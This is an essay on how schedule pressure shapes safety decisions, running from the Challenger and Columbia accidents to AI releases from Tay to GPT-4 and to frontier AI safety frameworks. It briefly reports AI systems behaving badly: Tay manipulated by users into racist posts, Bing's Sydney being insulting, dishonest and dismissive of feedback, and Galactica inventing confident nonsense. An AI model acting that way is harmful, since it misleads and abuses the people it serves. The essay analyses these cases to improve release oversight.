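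The commission blamed the decision largely on this failure of communication. Aldrich, Moore and two other senior officials all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director, Gene Thomas, was sure that he would have stopped the launch if he had known, but he said this after seven people had died, when it is easy to be sure. Knowing of the objection would have given the senior officials a better chance of deciding correctly, but they would have heard about it from Marshall managers who thought the matter was closed.

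### Schedule pressure and normalisation of deviance

The Rogers Commission's chapter on pressure described how NASA had promised more flights than it could prepare. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. Some contract staff worked 72 hours a week or more. Technicians took 45 parts for Challenger from other shuttles because spares had run short.

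The flight rate also left less time to learn from each mission. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after Challenger passed that review, inspectors found more O-ring damage on the previous shuttle's returned boosters. A company would make the same mistake if it approved its next AI model before studying the problems of the current one.

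Pressure could also lower safety standards openly. NASA planned to launch two spacecraft towards Jupiter in May 1986 with a new booster called Centaur. Missing that launch period would have meant waiting a year for the planets to line up again, whereas delaying Challenger would have meant waiting only for a warm afternoon. To save time, NASA left out safety improvements that it intended to make to a later version of the booster. After the Challenger accident, it set aside more than $75 million to add them.

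The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the Challenger launch. Reporters had heard rumours of a planned link with the crew during the president's State of the Union address, but investigators questioned everyone who would have arranged it and found no such plan. The pressure came from NASA's own schedule and from Thiokol's wish to please a major customer.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, arguing that the launch was a disastrous mistake and not misconduct. She called the process behind it normalisation of deviance. Engineers find something that the design does not allow, study it and decide that the system can tolerate it. The next time, they compare the fault with the previous one instead of with the original design, so a slightly worse result also seems acceptable. Each decision adds only a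 little risk, so the total can become large without anyone deciding to take a large risk.

Vaughan summarised the argument in a chapter of a NASA history volume (2006). O-ring erosion first appeared on the second shuttle flight. When a clean flight followed a bad one, engineers thought they had fixed the problem. They dismissed other warnings, such as the effect of cold, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually the damage became so common that they expected it. In testimony reported by Spaceflight Now, Vaughan said that seven of the nine flights in the year before the accident had O-ring erosion.

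Successful flights made the shuttle's O-ring erosion look safer than it was. Feynman argued that the O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so a flight that survived erosion was a warning and not proof of a safety margin. He put the shuttle's chance of failure at around one in a hundred per flight, in remarks quoted in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). At that rate, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. A perfectly safe shuttle would have a 100% chance, so NASA's unbroken record before Challenger was only weak evidence of safety. The students who judged a surgeon by whether his patient lived made a similar mistake.

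The two accounts agree more than their reputations suggest. The Rogers Commission also found that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the faulty joint as an acceptable risk, and Vaughan accepts that schedules mattered. They disagree about what the managers believed. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, summarises the commission's view: managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous and failed to prevent a predictable accident. In Vaughan's account, most of them sincerely thought the joints were safe enough, because years of reviews had supported that conclusion. Budget cuts and production targets had shaped what everyone at NASA regarded as normal, including people who never felt rushed.

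Vaughan's explanation, normalisation, fits the years before 1986 well. Even Boisjoly had accepted some erosion, and one of his charts explained why it was reasonable to keep flying in ordinary weather. The explanation fits the evening before the launch less well, because the engineers saw the danger and said so. Thiokol reversed its advice within about two hours of giving it, with hardly any new data, and pressure from its customer explains that reversal better. Normalisation probably kept a bad joint in service, and customer pressure probably led to its launch on a day when the engineers no longer considered the risk normal.

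The distinction affects what a company should change. Giving top managers more information should help if they lack it. But if the whole organisation has come to treat a fault as normal, they will receive the data with a reassuring assessment, and another approval meeting won't help much.

### Columbia and the date on the screen saver

NASA made many of the changes the commission recommended. It moved control of the shuttle programme to headquarters, brought astronauts into launch decisions and let engineers take part in readiness reviews at every level. In 2003 it nevertheless lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the external fuel tank hit the wing during launch. The damage caused the shuttle to break up on its return to Earth, and again all seven crew members died.

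The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam loss had much the same history as the O-ring problems. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but debris hit the shuttle on every flight. Over 113 missions, staff came to treat the damage mainly as something to repair between flights. Two missions before Columbia's last, foam broke away from a part of the tank where earlier known losses had been classified as in-flight anomalies, but this time managers did not classify it as one. They asked engineers to find the cause, but did not make further launches wait for the answer. They set the deadline after the next launch, then moved it until after Columbia's.

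NASA was also working towards 19 February 2004, when a shuttle was due to deliver Node 2, the section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station was late and over budget, and NASA had to regain the trust of the White House and Congress. The board found that the date was realistic when managers chose it in 2001. Other flights were then delayed but the final date stayed the same, so NASA eventually had to fit ten launches into less than 16 months.

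Every month, the heads of the shuttle and station programmes told NASA's administrator how many days they had to spare. More than half of the slides in these briefings typically dealt with the time left before Node 2. To recover lost days, managers approved holiday work, planned a third shift and cut some testing at the Kennedy Space Center. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the deadline. Employees found the screen saver funny because they did not think anyone could meet the deadline.

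The board asked whether NASA had put too much pressure on people to meet the date. Harold Gehman, its chairman, said that every manager had denied the pressure while every worker had reported it, according to *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003). The board believed the workers. The senior managers may have been sincere, since someone who sets a date and can move it may think of it as a plan, while the engineer who has to finish the tests may see no choice. A company that wants to know whether a launch date is distorting its tests should therefore ask the testers, preferably without their managers present.

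The link between the date and the accident is less certain. Columbia was on a research mission and wasn't going to the station, but a delay to one shuttle could affect others, and managers had already put off answering the foam question. After the launch, engineers asked for satellite pictures of the wing. This would have required turning the shuttle and probably lengthening the mission, which might have delayed a later launch. In her NASA chapter, Vaughan says the engineers were again asked to prove the flight was unsafe. Managers turned down their requests because they hadn't gone through the proper channels, and the engineers eventually stopped asking.

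Columbia seems to support Vaughan's explanation, since the pattern came back after NASA had reorganised, but it isn't an independent test because Vaughan worked for the board and wrote most of the chapter that compares the two accidents. NASA had also only partly carried out an important recommendation from the commission, which had wanted a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each centre kept its own safety staff, funded by the activities they were supposed to check.

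### Who may waive a rule

No safety representative took part in the Challenger teleconference, and the Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite one. Safety staff attended the meetings about Columbia's foam, but according to Vaughan they raised no challenge. They relied on the shuttle programme for their information and had little authority within it.

After the second accident, the board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would own the technical requirements and rule on every request to waive them, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to engineers across the agency. In 1985, Mulloy had been responsible both for getting boosters ready to fly and for deciding whether a constraint on them could be waived, and the new authority was meant to separate those two jobs.

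This arrangement addresses the conflict of interest more directly than another layer of review would. But the authority still depends on project teams for much of its data, and engineers who have worked with a fault for years can come to see it as normal, whoever pays them. In comments published by SpaceRef, critics argued that NASA had focused on the board's specific conditions for flying again and neglected deeper problems in how it made decisions. After flights resumed, the shuttle flew too few missions before its retirement in 2011 to show whether the critics were right.

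### A safety case that began with the answer

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to operate the system, where Boisjoly thought it belonged. Safety cases can fail too, as the loss of a British military aircraft showed.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and everyone aboard died. In the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the fire hazard but did not. The people responsible for the safety case generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated it as a document they had to produce to confirm this, and did not properly analyse important hazards.

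Ziva Kunda's account of motivated reasoning fits the Nimrod safety case well. Making the document longer wouldn't be enough to fix the problem, because a long technical document can provide plenty of support for what its writers already believe. Before accepting a safety case, a reviewer could ask what the team would have expected to find if the aircraft were unsafe, and whether they had looked for it. The Nimrod team would have found this awkward to answer, since an old aircraft with a dangerous design may fly for many years before the faults that would cause an accident occur together.

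### Drug approvals near a deadline

Researchers can't learn from accidents how often deadlines do harm, because investigators rarely study the rushed launches that went well. Drug approvals give them a larger set of decisions to study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has target dates for deciding on new drugs, under a law that also lets it charge companies for the reviews.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its review deadlines with drugs that it approved at other times. Approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved then were more likely to have later safety problems, including market withdrawals and new warnings of serious risks. The FDA challenged the study's data, and the researchers defended their conclusion in reply.

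Even with perfect data, the comparison would be inconclusive, because drugs were not randomly assigned to early or late decisions. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs quickly and spend longer on difficult ones, which would then reach the deadline more often and cause more problems afterwards even if nobody had rushed. The bunching of decisions near the deadline is easier to interpret. It suggests that the deadline affects when reviewers decide, though not necessarily that it makes them decide badly.

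If a regulator can meet its deadline by refusing a drug or asking for more data, the deadline does not force it to approve the drug on incomplete evidence. A company that has announced a launch date to customers can meet that date only by launching. A simple precaution is to announce the date of the decision and leave the release date open.

### Auditors whom the factory did not choose

The best evidence on independent reviewers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where large factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

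Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly divided factories into two groups, one of which continued as before. In the other, they randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements to check them, and later the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

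Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the new system reported much more honestly. The factories they visited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report. The experiment took place in a real market with professional auditors, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the new system happened to get cleaner factories.

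The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory and how much came from the repeat checks or the bonus. The checks may matter a great deal, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee has no reason to please the factory but also has little reason to work hard if nobody looks at the results. Adopting only the central fund might therefore bring less improvement than the full set of changes did.

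### Applying this to AI releases

A fixed launch date can affect an AI company as it affected NASA. When development runs late, managers can keep the date by cutting tests or letting an investigation finish after the launch. Engineers can object, but if the company expects them to prove that a model will cause harm, they will usually fail, because a new model has no record of use and a laboratory test that finds a problem can't prove that the problem will occur outside the laboratory. Whoever chairs a release meeting can instead ask for evidence that the system is ready and treat a missing result as a reason to wait.

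The Gujarat findings also apply to outside reviewers of AI systems. A company that chooses and pays its own reviewers, and decides whether to rehire them, gives them much the same reason to be lenient as the factories gave their auditors. But the auditors in Gujarat measured smoke and waste water against a legal limit, and a second inspector could repeat the measurement. Two competent people may disagree about which tests of an AI model matter, let alone what score is good enough, and assigning reviewers at random can't settle that disagreement.

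Normalisation is also harder to notice without an agreed physical standard. An O-ring was not supposed to erode, and foam was not supposed to fall off the tank, so NASA's engineers could at least compare what they saw with the design. Developers don't specify in the same detail how a language model should respond to every request. If each new model misbehaves slightly more than the last, staff who compare it only with its predecessor may never see an obvious point at which to object. Comparing it with results from much earlier models too would help a little.

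Unlike NASA after liftoff, an AI company can reverse a launch by withdrawing the model, provided it runs only on the company's own computers. A team under pressure may therefore be tempted to launch first and finish testing later, assuming that someone will be willing to switch the model off.

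## Early AI releases, from Tay to GPT-4, 2016–2023

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Over the next seven years, Meta and Microsoft released other systems, and users found faults in them within days. OpenAI held a model back for nine months because it feared misuse, and Google kept its own chatbot from the public until a rival's chatbot succeeded. These releases were much easier to undo than a shuttle launch, and some developers came to believe that releasing a system was the best way to test it.

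### Tay

Microsoft designed the chatbot Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) explained that the company already ran a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users, and wondered whether a similar one would succeed in a very different culture. Staff built filters, ran user studies and stress-tested Tay, mainly to make talking to it pleasant. They expected Tay to improve as more people used it, so Twitter seemed a natural place to launch it.

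Within 24 hours of Tay's release, a group of users had exploited a weakness that Microsoft had overlooked. Tay's replies drew on what people tweeted at it, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how internet trolls sent it offensive phrases.

XiaoIce was good evidence that people enjoy talking to a chatbot, but poor evidence of how Twitter users would treat one. Tay's tests had a similar gap, because someone who wants a pleasant conversation is unlikely to find the faults that a hostile user would. Another month of the same tests might not have helped, but a single day of testing by a few people assigned to make Tay misbehave probably would have.

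Microsoft apologised and promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, and Tay began tweeting about drugs. In its apology, Microsoft also argued that developers can't predict every misuse and need to learn from their mistakes, often in public. OpenAI later made much the same argument.

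### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by predicting one word at a time. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI published only a version less than a tenth of that size. The company worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam or abuse, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It was not sure that withholding the full model was right and called the decision an experiment. It knew that other researchers could build a copy, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

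In February, OpenAI promised only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. It started using the term "staged release" in May, when it published a larger version. By November it was calling staged release its original plan, although the February announcement did not mention any later releases.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
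| February | 124 million | Larger versions might help people produce deceptive or abusive text |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | There was no strong evidence of misuse |

Meanwhile, OpenAI arranged for four research organisations to study the larger versions of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped select the GPT-2 text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained the model further and got it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

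OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. But if 1 in 100 articles is machine-written and the detector is right about 95% of articles of either kind, about five in six of the articles it flags will be genuine. Out of 10,000 articles, it will catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

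These results were reasons for caution, but OpenAI released the full model in November, partly because it seemed only slightly more convincing than the version already public. OpenAI reported that Cornell's readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. Withholding the model would also have achieved little by then, because Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues had built their own 1.5-billion-parameter version at Brown University, described it in *OpenGPT-2*, and published its weights. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

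OpenAI compared the full model with the 774-million-parameter version it had already released, much as NASA's engineers came to accept O-ring damage by comparing each fault with the last one. The full model's credibility score was only 0.19 higher than that version's, but 0.84 higher than that of the version released in May. OpenAI had a better excuse than NASA, because it could not recall the 774-million version and could prevent only the extra harm from the full model. Publishing weights in stages is therefore less cautious than it looks, since each release weakens the case for holding back the next.

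### Was the caution publicity?

Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision from the start. François Chollet, creator of a popular AI programming library, called it a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Anima Anandkumar, another well-known researcher, accused the company of using danger as clickbait. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academics who study language processing were mostly critical and that some thought the model was nothing special.

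The best evidence for the charge is that OpenAI briefed journalists before it announced GPT-2. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that reporters had seen results from the large model but no researchers he knew of had. The Next Web found the briefing fairly normal but blamed OpenAI for mixing news about one model with a general warning about AI, which led to headlines about a machine too dangerous to release. OpenAI replied that it had been unsure whether GPT-2 was safe and had never known it to be dangerous.

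After February, OpenAI spent months negotiating access for outside researchers and published results that did not favour release, which a company that wanted only publicity need not have done. It may well have enjoyed the attention too, but its caution could still have been sincere. The publicity also created a safety risk. Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2. They attributed this discussion, which had died down by May, to the media coverage.

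It's harder to say whether the caution was a mistake, because a harmless model and a successful delay would have produced much the same evidence. OpenAI found hardly any misuse, and concluded that low-skilled attackers were less of an immediate threat than it had thought. GPT-2 did not produce the feared flood of fake text in those nine months. But OpenAI's researchers admitted that they couldn't easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals, and the most capable version was not public while they were looking.

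OpenAI's decision to delay the full model was reasonable given what it knew in February, even if its particular fear turned out to be exaggerated. Critics could reply that the delay itself did harm. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, argued that people had learned to distrust edited photographs because everybody knew about Photoshop, and that wide access to GPT-2 would protect them in the same way. That may be right in the long run, but people could learn from the smaller versions, and a nine-month delay was a fairly small sacrifice while nobody knew how the full model would be used.

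### Two launches in November 2022

Meta released Galactica, a family of six models trained on scientific writing, in mid-November 2022. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, advertised Galactica's ability to write a whole paper, with references and formulas, from a short prompt. Users soon found that it produced confident nonsense. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reported that the team took down the public demo within three days and thanked people for their feedback. LeCun complained that people had casually misused it.

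Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, noted that even after Meta withdrew the demo, anybody could still use the model's published code.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks after Meta withdrew its public demo of Galactica. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" and asked users to report problems. In the announcement, OpenAI (2022) listed the system's faults, starting with plausible answers that were wrong or made no sense. Galactica had the same fault, but Meta had offered it to scientists, for whom invented facts and references would be especially harmful. Whether a system is fit for release depends partly on what its developer tells people to use it for.

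The decision to launch ChatGPT was close. In a podcast by OpenAI (2025), Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, recalled that co-founder Ilya Sutskever put ten hard questions to the model the night before the launch and found only about five of the answers acceptable. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the team could always ask whether two more weeks of training would produce a better model, but the approaching holidays helped force a release.

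A date did influence the decision to release ChatGPT, but staff do not seem to have been too enthusiastic about it. They mostly doubted that people would find it useful. Chen thought that developers get used to a model's abilities so quickly that they cannot see it as a newcomer would. Familiarity can therefore make a team undervalue a system as well as overvalue it.

OpenAI greatly underestimated demand for ChatGPT. Willison (2023) quotes a magazine report that staff bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days and 100 million by January, the latter according to estimates cited in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023). Many employees, including some who worked on safety, had not realised that it had launched.

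The loss from releasing an unfit system, B, grows with the number of people who use it. If a company expects 100,000 users and gets 100 million, B may be a thousand times larger than it assumed, even if each conversation is as safe as the tests suggested. A preview works as a small first step only if the developer limits how many people can join. OpenAI ran short of computing power and its site kept crashing, but OpenAI did not plan these limits as a safety measure.

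Turley said he was glad OpenAI had not waited, because users had provided so much feedback. But he was looking back on an enormous success, and people tend to rate a decision more highly when it has turned out well.

### Google's hesitation and Bard

Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, before ChatGPT came out, but had not made it generally available. The company had some reason to worry about how people would react. One of its researchers, Blake Lemoine, had decided that LaMDA was sentient after it agreed with his leading questions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

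After ChatGPT's success, Google hurried to announce its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. It built Bard on a lightweight version of LaMDA and opened it to a small group of trusted testers. The next day, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot. According to Neuron Makers, an anonymous online history, the timing was deliberate.

Google may have made the less noticeable mistake of holding back LaMDA when it was fit for release. It missed months of feedback and let OpenAI become the best-known maker of chatbots. But ChatGPT's popularity showed only that people wanted a chatbot, not that LaMDA was ready, and the other launches that winter gave some support to Google's earlier worries.

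Delay had clearly become more harmful by 2023, which made a higher risk acceptable. Google could therefore have refused to release a model in 2022 and approved it in 2023 without learning anything new about it. But much of the added harm from waiting fell on Google itself, while users would bear much of the harm from a bad chatbot. Starting with trusted testers was a sensible compromise because it limited the harm to users while the company caught up.

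After Galactica's failure, Chirag Shah, who studies search technology, said that big technology companies feel they must release such systems because "otherwise someone else might" (quoted in Hasnain, 2022). This pressure did not affect every developer equally. Anthropic delayed its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar one. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, later co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for avoiding the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's launch seemed to have caused.

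### Bing and the complaint from India

Within days of the launch of Bing's chatbot, users found that its replies could be insulting, sulky and dishonest. Its most famous conversation was with Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter. Microsoft and OpenAI then rushed to reassure the public.

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney, whose replies included "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). According to the same thread, the chatbot also argued with the user and rejected feedback. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, thought the chatbot showed all the faults that people saw in Bing in February 2023.

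Microsoft told Digital Trends that Sydney was an old code name for a feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing more than a year before. If so, Gupta may not have used the model that went into the new Bing. But a fault in an earlier version was a good reason to check for it in the next. Semafor criticised the company for not disclosing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India or what it had learned there.

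OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to move slowly because the chatbot might give inaccurate and strange answers, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Techyes. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review advanced models before release. Microsoft dates its procedures to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models it reviewed.

A later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Madhyamam, claimed that Microsoft had nevertheless tested GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed it. These accounts don't necessarily contradict each other, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 for a wider release after the Indian test had begun, though that review would have come too late to protect the people already in the test.

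Nobody has shown that the executives who approved Bing's launch had read the complaint from India. They may have lacked the information, as top NASA officials did before the Challenger launch. But Gupta had posted the complaint on Microsoft's own website, and OpenAI had warned Microsoft directly, so ignorance is a weaker explanation than it was for Tay. Microsoft had a rare chance to challenge Google in search and was probably willing to accept some embarrassment to take it.

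After launching its new Bing chatbot, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and fifty per day because long conversations seemed to confuse the chatbot, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. The company could have set these limits before launch with little downside.

### Learning by release

By 2023, OpenAI had a general argument for releasing systems early and improving them afterwards. It held that no laboratory can foresee everything people will do with a system, so a developer has to learn from real use. It also argued that releasing a series of gradually more capable systems gives everyone else time to adapt, whereas a company that works in secret for years may surprise the world with something very powerful.

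The argument has considerable merit. Twitter trolls took a day to find a vulnerability in Tay that Microsoft's user studies had missed, and OpenAI's staff could not predict whether people would like ChatGPT. Chen added that a company that withholds a system loses the feedback that would make it safer. If something goes wrong, the developer can withdraw the system. Turley compared this approach to ordinary software, which companies update often and fix when it breaks.

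Releasing a system early and fixing problems afterward works best when users notice the harm quickly and the developer can undo it. Users saw Bing's insults immediately and posted them online, and Microsoft could impose a limit the same week. But someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect it with what happens later, so the developer may not hear about it.

Rare, severe harm is a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose that a disaster occurs with a small probability r in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance of getting through n conversations without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out a given rate with 95% confidence, the developer needs this chance to be no more than 5%, so the highest rate still compatible with a clean record satisfies

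(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small r, the left-hand side is close to e^(−rn), and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this gives

r ≈ 3/n.

A million conversations without a disaster rule out only disaster rates above about three per million conversations. If 100 million people then have one conversation each, the developer could still expect up to about 300 disasters. A longer trial would lower this limit, but if one disaster could kill thousands of people, nobody should wait for disasters to happen to learn the true rate. The calculation also assumes that future users will resemble past ones, but a terrorist looking for help with a weapon may not join the trial.

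Published weights are another exception, because a developer can still learn from Galactica's or GPT-2's failures but can apply the lesson only to the next model.

A company also learns from releasing a system only if somebody studies the results before the next step. Microsoft received a complaint from India more than two months before Bing's launch, but still seemed unprepared in February. Society had little time to adapt to ChatGPT, which went from an obscure preview to about 100 million users in two months and led competitors to speed up. A gradual release needs limits on how fast access grows and a decision at each step about whether to continue, with stopping as a real option.

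### The testing of GPT-4

OpenAI took more care with GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. Before the launch, it gave early versions to outside specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023). A company can't responsibly discover such dangers by releasing a model and waiting for complaints. OpenAI published the findings in a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

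The usual figure for GPT-4's period of testing and safety work is about six months, and people later judged the testing of newer models against it. It is a rough standard, because it does not show how many people tested the model, how long each of them had, or whether they tested the version that the public would use. Some users also had access before the period ended, because Microsoft had opened the new Bing, which ran on GPT-4, to them weeks before OpenAI announced the model.

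## Thresholds written in advance, 2023–2026

A company can protect a release decision from some launch pressure by deciding, before the model exists, what would stop the release. At that point nobody has spent months on the model or promised it to customers, so staff have less reason to want a particular answer. Stopping rules like these helped managers drop a failing product in the 1997 experiment. AI companies began writing their own in 2023, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted twelve that had published them.

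### From capability to safeguard

Most of these policies work as if-then rules that specify what the company must do if a model reaches a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines a capability threshold as a level of ability that would pose severe risk and require new protections.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced a first version from December 2023, covers three abilities: making biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat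 without human intervention. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

OpenAI's staff run automated tests on every model that the framework covers, with warning scores chosen in advance. They test a version that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals, and give it the best tools available. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower, more thorough studies, such as laboratory experiments. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether these reduce the risk enough. It then advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee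 oversees the process.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter protections than the last. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. An earlier version of the policy allowed Anthropic to release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if Anthropic had added the ASL-3 protections and checked that the model did not need stronger ones.

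Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed in May 2024 with a framework built around Critical Capability Levels. According to ConductAtlas' machine-written summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, developers must write a safety case and an internal governance body must approve it before the company can release a model widely.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (before February 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
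|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical | Capability thresholds tied to AI Safety Levels | Critical Capability Levels |
| Needed for wide release | Safeguards that make severe harm sufficiently unlikely | The protections for the model's level | An approved safety case |
| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |

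### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the company's accounts of how each kind of harm could happen, decides whether the framework covers doubtful cases, and can demand more tests or consult outside experts. But it can't block a release, because OpenAI's leadership may reject its advice. The board can overrule executives, though it depends on them for much of what it knows.

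OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible when choosing between two safeguards that would work equally well. But the instruction also means that safety reviewers have to think about the downsides of delay, which executives already have plenty of reason to consider. After the Columbia accident, investigators wanted NASA's technical reviewers to have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

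OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary, with some limits for sensitive information. An executive who overrules the group therefore risks having colleagues find out, which gives the group's advice some force if employees ask for the summaries.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had more formal power. Under versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy before February 2026, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to release it. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder can oppose a chief executive more easily than a junior safety manager can, but also has much more to gain from a successful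 launch.

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board could in principle have avoided some of this conflict, since each company's reviewers might be less attached to the other's product. But the board could stop only releases that were submitted to it, and Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without its approval. A company could make an approval requirement harder to bypass by setting up its systems to block outside access to a model until the reviewers have recorded their approval.

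### Dangerous until shown otherwise

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers had to try to prove that the boosters would fail. AI companies can reverse that burden of proof by treating a model as dangerous unless they can rule the danger out. OpenAI did this in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI rated it High in biology as a precaution and applied the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

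A short calculation shows when this makes sense. Let q be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, B the expected loss from releasing such a model without safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards work perfectly, adding them costs C for certain, while leaving them out costs qB on average. The company should therefore add them when

q > C/B.

If C = 1 and B = 50, the limit is 2%. Few tests could show that q is lower than that, so "we can't rule it out" is enough reason to act. If the only adequate precaution is a halt with C = 20, the limit rises to 40%, and a 10% chance of danger justifies the safeguards (C = 1) but not the halt. B is larger for a Critical ability than for a High one, which lowers the limit. Even so, a company facing a long halt has a strong motive to ask for proof.

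OpenAI used the same approach for a Critical threshold in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules.

The burden of proof does not shift for every model. If the automated tests stay below their warning scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend nothing further. OpenAI regards any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. A model just under the warning score is therefore hard to classify, and the framework leaves the decision to the group.

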